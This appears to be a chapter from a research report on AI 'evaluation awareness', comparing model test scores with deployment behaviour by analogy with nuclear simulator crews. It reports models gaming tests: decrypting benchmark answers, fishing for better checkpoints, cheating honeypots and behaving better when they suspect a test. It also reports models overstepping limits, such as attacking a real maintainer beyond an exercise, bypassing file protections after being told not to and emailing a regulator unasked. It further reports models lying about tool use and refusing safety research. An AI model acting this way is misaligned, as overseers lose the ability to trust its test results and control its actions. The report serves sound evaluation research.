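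Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. Like a hypervigilant simulator crew, a model may behave more carefully than usual because it expects a test, or, like a cavalier crew, less carefully because nothing seems real. But operators always know whether they are in a simulator, whereas a model has to infer whether it is in a test from the text it receives, so it can miss a test or mistake real work for one.

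### How recognition can distort a score

Recognising a test does not by itself make the score wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m when it does not suspect a test and at a rate n when it does. It suspects a test in a proportion a of test runs and a proportion b of deployment runs. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, then

deployment rate − test rate = (a − b)(m − n)

The score is right if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (a = b), or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour (m = n).

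In an invented example, a model suspects it is being tested in 80 per cent of test runs and 20 per cent of deployment runs. If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 10 per cent otherwise, it misbehaves in 2.8 per cent of test runs and 8.2 per cent of deployment runs, so the test makes it look about three times as safe as it is. If suspicion instead makes the model careless, so that it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when suspicious and 1 per cent otherwise, the test makes it look about three times as dangerous as it is.

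### Remarks in the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators can count how often that text mentions a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this when it tests models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended and keeps to the limits it has been given. A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily believe it, but one that raises it almost every time has many opportunities to act on it.

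*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level in a few months.

A model's remarks about being tested can miss many cases in which it recognises a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the earlier Claude Mythos 5 through simulated cybersecurity exercises. In only 2 per cent of runs did the model mention in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test. The model may have recognised the test without writing this down, or the question may have given it the idea.

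### Asking the model directly

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, by answering questions with two options, such as whether a user would act on the output or an evaluator would score it. For each model, the researchers used the combination of up to five questions, from a set of 20, that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the proportion of answers that call it an evaluation.

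The results are reported as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

In the bell-curve model used earlier for operators and radiologists, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so the 12 AI models had sensitivities (d′) of about 1.0 to 1.7, compared with about 1.4 for the radiologists reading mammograms at work. With a sensitivity of 1.7 and a threshold halfway between the two curves, an AI model would flag about 81 per cent of evaluations and 19 per cent of real conversations. If the threshold were set on the assumption that only one conversation in 100 was a test, giving both kinds of error equal weight,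 it would be higher and the model would flag only about 4 per cent of evaluations.

The results depend on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind the request, GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as evaluations. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified them as evaluations more than 89 per cent of the time. The results also depend on which model wrote the transcripts of real use. In a comparison of six models, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Li and colleagues attribute about 11 per cent of the variation in scores to the model that wrote the transcript, enough to change which judge ranks highest.

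Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it more likely to suspect a test in any conversation. If this raises all scores equally, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The AUROC would change if the question raised suspicion mostly about ambiguous conversations. A model could also hide that it recognises a test, and Li and colleagues did not check for this. They treat the result as an upper limit on how often a model would recognise a test unprompted, assuming its answers are honest.

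Smaller models that anyone can download are worse at recognising tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 500 chat transcripts to 37 such models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

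Some of these models were probably recognising the style of a benchmark rather than its purpose. Nayan and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that paired each style (benchmark or casual) with each purpose (test or real use), and the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it classified nearly every benchmark-style prompt as a test.

### Reading internal states

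A probe looks for recognition in the numbers a model computes as it processes text, so it does not depend on what the model chooses to write. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six downloadable models. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the model, they subtracted the numbers for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the differences. This gives a direction, v, in the space of the model's internal states. The probe score for a new prompt is

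s = a · v

where a is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and v has length 1. A high score means that the state looks more like talking to a real user.

For all six models, the probe at the best layer separated real users' prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. But when Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs per model on the honesty benchmark, another model judged that at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no awareness of being tested. Probe scores also hardly predicted which prompts would produce a remark about being tested, with correlations that never exceeded 0.19 and were mostly no better than for a random direction.

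In four of the models, Heidari and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction v while the model was writing. Shifting the internal state towards the evaluation side raised the average awareness rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, although its ordinary variation predicts little. The experiment measured stated awareness, not whether the model became more honest.

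A probe can also detect a prompt's style rather than its purpose, because real users seldom write prompts like those in benchmarks. But Nayan and colleagues found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers to below chance. A model may therefore represent the difference between tests and real use internally but fail to use it when asked.

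### An unrealistic environment or an unusual task

A model can recognise a test from flaws in the environment, such as a simulated user who writes oddly or a tool that returns an implausible result. It can also recognise one from the task, if real users rarely ask for anything similar. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of clue.

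The investigators tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage work on AI safety. Another model played the user and wrote the results of the assistant's tool calls. To check how realistic the environment was, the investigators summarised tasks from real sessions in which Institute staff had used a coding assistant, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one side by side and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time, which suggests that the environment showed few signs of being a test.

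The sabotage scenarios used the same environment, but every model compared in this way still rated them as more test-like than the real sessions. Most of the remaining recognition therefore seems to come from the task, so better simulated tools would not remove it.

When the task itself makes a model suspect a test, this does less harm if the same task also occurs in deployment. A model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to alter another model's values will also suspect one when a real researcher asks, which brings a and b closer together. Souly and colleagues make this point, but add that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. Nobody can observe b for those tasks.

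In the sabotage study, replies from an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. The model running the scenario could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model's replies suggested suspicion, so such rates depend partly on which version of the conversation the investigators count.

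Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, though two often refused to help with safety research that they described as concerning. The lack of sabotage would be fairly reassuring if the models did not suspect a test, but a model that did suspect one might have behaved well for that reason. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident that it would not be caught.

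### Better behaviour because of the test

Models that mention a test often behave well, but this does not show that recognising it improved their behaviour. A crude scenario could make both the test and the right action obvious. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, investigators have to vary awareness while keeping the task the same.

One way to test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to alter the model's internal state. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training. Suppressing a feature associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more, as would be expected if awareness had been limiting misbehaviour. However, that feature may also help the model recognise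 harmful requests, so suppressing it could remove more than evaluation awareness.

Adding a sentence to the prompt is a simpler intervention. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a "honeypot", a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, and in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single honeypot.

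The same post suggests that honeypots can give a misleading comparison between models. In a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, but peralice's impression was that the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about equally often. If so, the honeypots lack even relative validity for this pair, because they show a large difference in honesty where there is little or none.

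To estimate how often awareness affects a choice, Anthropic's investigators read the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model rated whether awareness of a test had shaped something Claude did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. In the formula above, m − n remains unknown, so a reader cannot correct the misbehaviour rate even if awareness is common.

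Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way does not show that the model could have found the information for a user.

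### Worse behaviour because nothing seems real

A model may do things in an apparent simulation that it would avoid if people appeared to be at risk. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts, identical except that one presented the situation as real and the other as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5 per cent of the time in the real version and 10.7 per cent in the hypothetical version. Ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference, and the share of clearly compliant answers barely changed.

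A security incident at UK AISI raised the same question about a much more capable model. In July 2026, as an exercise, the Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Investigators had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses on general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

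Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated, so the obvious explanation was that it attacked because it thought no real person was there. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. They edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a program without internet access supplied the responses. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

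With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the edits did not reduce the attack rate, and even with all 16 the model continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section to the summary instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

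If the model had attacked because it believed nothing was real, convincing evidence that the situation was real should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" instead, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. The crews in Halden's masked tube rupture also drew a conclusion from an uninformative sign, the absence of radiation. But their mistakes did not all serve one purpose, whereas all the model's clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

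The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that recognised this could have ignored the added evidence for that reason. The investigators excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the result. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5, which also carried out attacks on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether similar behaviour occurred elsewhere. They distinguish awareness of a simulation, which may make a model misbehave more than it would in deployment, from awareness of an alignment test, which may make it misbehave less.

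| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack outside the exercise | What its reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Rarely considered an alignment test (2% of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Usually stated that its tools returned fabricated results (89%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Sometimes stated this (24%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Considered an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |

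GPT-6 Astra's rate could be too high as an estimate for deployment, because the model may have thought its actions had no effect. Opus 5.5's could be too low, because the model may have avoided attacks to pass the test. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement in Anthropic's later models comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

They recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that its environment is simulated. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. Some models also wrongly state in deployment that they are in a simulation, and a model that makes this mistake could do real damage. A nuclear crew is very unlikely to mistake a real control room for a simulator, so an investigator can more safely discount the crew's cavalier behaviour in a training session.

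### Where awareness changed little

The line about a benchmark sharply reduced Fable 5.2's cheating but had almost no effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Two versions of the same product can therefore need different corrections, and a measured effect of test awareness may not hold for the next release.

Nayan and colleagues also tested how 35 models responded to 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of requests in their original form, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Comparing the two introductions is closer to comparing test with deployment, and the average difference between them is only one percentage point. Both introductions may have made the models more cautious,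 so the lower compliance under grading may not be a response to being tested. Averages can hide large effects on particular models, and one model complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was hypothetical.

The results also depended on the scoring. A language model judging the answers found 21 statistically significant effects among 140 combinations of model and introduction, while a keyword search found one. Across the whole study, Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and its effects, and only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to be more easily influenced by how a request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). The other pairs were only weakly related, so the researchers conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safe a model will be in deployment.

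A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Describing what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. The closest parallel in nuclear crews is prominent hypothesis bias, where the effect depends on whether the crew expects the accident that occurs. A crew that knows only that it is being examined still has to work out what has gone wrong with the plant.

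## Comparing AI test scores with behaviour in deployment

The Oak Ridge investigators tried to calibrate simulator times against plant records, but had too few usable events. An AI developer can collect hundreds of thousands of real conversations within weeks of releasing a model and check its test predictions against them. OpenAI has done this for several models. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, OpenAI's method usually predicted the direction of the change, but one predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21.

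### Replaying earlier conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, choose user messages at random and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show a given kind is its predicted rate. After release, they run the same grading model on real conversations with the new model.

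Their main test used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave, then compared the predictions with about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They registered predictions before the release, but improved the replay software and revised the predictions in April, before looking at the results. The revised predictions were therefore blind, but were made after the conversations had taken place.

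The table shows seven of the 20 categories. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
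| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and 15 of its 20 predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 also puts 13 of the 20 within a factor of two, so much of the accuracy comes from the similarity of successive models. In Williams and colleagues' preregistered test, replay did not significantly outperform this assumption (p = 0.66).

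Replay helped more when behaviour changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Developers most need a warning about these categories, but they cannot tell beforehand which ones they will be.

Across three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a method that only distinguished common kinds from rare ones would also produce a high correlation.

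### How ordinary tests did

OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven. For extremist content, every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

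Scores on difficult prompts also do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7 per cent of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but to about 0.11 per cent of real messages. Error rates from the masked tube rupture at Halden have the same limitation. Williams and colleagues tried to convert the prompt scores into real rates using data from earlier models. Replay was more accurate than this conversion in six of the nine categories, but they do not treat the comparison as confirmatory because they corrected an error in it after seeing the results.

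The models could also recognise ordinary tests easily. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of the runs in every group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Tests with secret questions were as easy to recognise as public ones. Tests were often recognisable from their format, for example when the prompt read like an exam question.

In ordinary alignment tests, signs of evaluation awareness were two to three orders of magnitude more common than in real traffic. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of test runs and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. In replayed conversations, these rates were within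 a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

### Why some predictions failed

A replay can mispredict a new model's rate of misbehaviour because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay software differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The topics were the same, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the software or from chance. The software caused the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

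Oak Ridge could not make this separation because its simulated events differed from the real ones in many ways at once. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be to put a crew through its own past accident again, with the crew having no memory of the first time.

If replay were always wrong by the same factor, a developer could use that factor to correct the next prediction. The table shows the observed rate divided by the predicted rate. For rare misbehaviour, this ratio is effectively the factor k from the earlier bias example.

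| Observed rate ÷ predicted rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hateful content | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

For harassment, multiplying each prediction by about 1.8 would have brought it close to the observed rate every time. For violent wrongdoing, applying the correction from GPT-5.2 would have made the prediction for GPT-5.4 four times too high. Some of the predicted rates are based on few cases, so part of this variation may be due to chance.

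### What replay misses

The replay covers a single reply, so it may miss problems that develop as a user and a model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Because the same graders scored the predictions and the real conversations, good agreement does not show that the graders were right. If they missed half of all lies in both settings, the prediction would still look accurate.

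Tasks that use tools are harder to replay. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool results and read-only network access. A judge comparing real and simulated endings mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

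Rare failures are the most serious gap. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour had a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent, so a misbehaviour just below it would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Making constructed tests more realistic

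Developers still need constructed tests for situations that past conversations do not contain. In many of these, as in UK AISI's sabotage study, an "auditor" model simulates the user and the tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to make such tests more convincing. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the version that seems most like real use. The other technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software, so that its instructions and tools match those used in deployment.

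To measure realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of the tested model one test transcript and one real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time. Critique refinement raised how often the test was chosen from 10 to 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14 to 23 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. It also made the models less likely to mention that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before.

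The tests remained easy to recognise even when the task was real. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks, and neither technique alone reached 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results in a similar comparison with older models. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the two studies also used different software and real sessions.

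Greater realism also changed what the tests measured. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a person in charge. The more realistic versions seldom created that situation, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. The changes in score therefore do not isolate the effect of evaluation awareness.

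Critique refinement is expensive. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that spending a similar amount on longer audits with more attempts uncovered more concerning behaviour but produced less realistic transcripts. Such audits are therefore better for finding out what a model might do than for estimating how often it would do it, which benefits from more realism.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead started from real coding sessions that users had made public. An auditor continued each session for up to three exchanges and steered it towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. A judge compared these transcripts with other real sessions and preferred them 42 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the original sessions and 29 per cent for tests built from scratch. However, much of each transcript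 was real, so the judge may have been responding mainly to that part.

In 900 of these audits, no model said outright that it was being tested, though in five a model raised the possibility. One of the three models, Kimi K3, continued to bypass file protections after being explicitly told not to, while the other two stopped. This fits a warning from its developer, Moonshot, that the model can be excessively proactive. This agreement is modest evidence that the test can identify a tendency, but it doesn't show that the test correctly measures how often the behaviour occurs.

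### When a developer has no traffic of its own

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with "deployment" prompts by how often the Beam model mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except in tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules, where it sometimes pointed out the trick. But the deployment prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, not from people using Beam. Similar rates also do not show that Beam would behave similarly in tests and in real use. Reflection notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

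Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat, a set of public conversations, can stand in for recent conversations. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. Outside investigators can therefore learn something from public conversations, though less than a developer can from its own. This matters particularly for models that people download and run themselves, because nobody may be monitoring how those models behave.

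Reflection has also started a field trial in which Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office. The model chooses suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Andon Labs, Reflection's partner in the trial, limits spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Because these controls may stop a harmful action before it takes effect, the investigators record what Beam attempts as well as what happens. A nuclear plant could not let a crew handle a real tube rupture under similar protection.

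### Familiar tasks

Memorising the answer to a test question helps a model much less in deployment than practising a tube rupture helps a crew during a real one, because most users will ask the model for something else.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Of the two models that had not seen the published method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's improvement at a comparable running time, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised the paper describing the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from.

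Owen and Bye attribute that score mostly to memory, but someone who saw only the results might conclude that the newer model was a better inventor. Familiarity with the published method did not guarantee success. Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments, and even GPT-6 Astra did not match the original result.

Leaked answers can also distort an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a model has already seen a share f of the tasks, solves those with probability q, and solves new tasks with probability p. Then

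score = fq + (1 − f)p

If a model solves 40 per cent of new tasks and 90 per cent of familiar ones, and a quarter of the test's tasks are familiar, it scores 52.5 per cent. A second model that is equally good at new tasks but has seen none of the test's tasks before scores 40 per cent. The test ranks the first model higher even though both would do equally well on new work. Removing known test questions from the training data reduces this problem, but a model may still find the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

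### Different setups, different scores

A test score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. An adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the model's best scores as 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls "a special test setup".

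Both scores are correct. The adapted setup is the better guide for users whose software preserves the model's reasoning in the same way, and the standard setup is better for other users.

Different tests of the same tendency can rank two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside the exercise far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may have thought they had no effect. The tasks and definitions also differed, but a customer looking for the safer model could choose either one, depending on the test.

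*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also found that scores on five safety benchmarks depended on the test procedure as well as the model. The benchmarks were reasonably valid for concrete harms, but much less so for harms that depend on social norms or context.

### Automatic scores and acceptable work

Automatically scored tests tend to use work that a program can judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) instead gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 65 per cent on average. A report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unfit to publish, so the score does not show what share of the models' work was usable.

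The gap remained in later models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models tested fell short of the standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability. A high benchmark score is therefore not enough to show that an employer would accept a model's work.

Automatic scores can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A passes an automatic check on 90 per cent of tasks, and people accept half of the work that passes. Model B passes on 80 per cent, and people accept 70 per cent of the work that passes. Model A scores higher on the check, but people accept its work on 45 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for model B.

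A model may also exploit a test's scoring. In Owen and Bye's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a weak method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A program that recorded only the best result would have counted the gains, but the investigators noticed the repeats and excluded them.

In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had verified one of eight benchmarks under review and judged three to be flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

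### Where the analogy holds and fails

Crews and models can both behave differently in a test and in real use, but investigators have different means of measuring the difference.

| | Control-room crews | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Hours of a crew's time and a simulator | Often small, though some runs cost thousands of dollars |
| Replaying real events | Rare | Easy for chats, harder for tasks with tools |
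| Memory of earlier trials | Crews remember and discuss them | Separate runs can start afresh, but training may include the test |
| Records of real use | Few and incomplete | Many, but mostly private |
| Change over time | Gradual | New versions every few months |
| Records of severe failures | Very few | Very few |

Investigators can give a model the same prompt many times and change a single sentence, whereas a crew would remember the first attempt. Unlike runs with a million different crews, a million runs of one model measure only that model. The measurement is precise but may reveal little about the next model. A model's blind spot can also affect every user at once, rather than only the plant where one crew works.

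A correction measured for one model may also soon be out of date. OpenAI sampled GPT-5.1's conversations for only four weeks before moving on to GPT-5.2. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came about 11 weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Nuclear analysts have too few events to estimate a correction, but they can expect next year's crews to resemble this year's.

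AI records are abundant but of limited use to outsiders. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations and found that only 26 released step-by-step records from which anyone could estimate a failure rate per attempt. Even those rates are not directly comparable if one study counts failures per tool call and another per minute.

Severe failures may have few real opportunities to occur, even across a very large number of conversations. If a failure has not occurred in n independent opportunities, the upper 95 per cent limit on its rate is about 3/n. If a model has had a million harmless conversations but could have caused serious damage in only 100 of them, the limit is about 3 per cent for those 100 situations, compared with three in a million for all conversations. Developers can construct more such situations, but they then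 rely on tests where they have the fewest real events to check them against.
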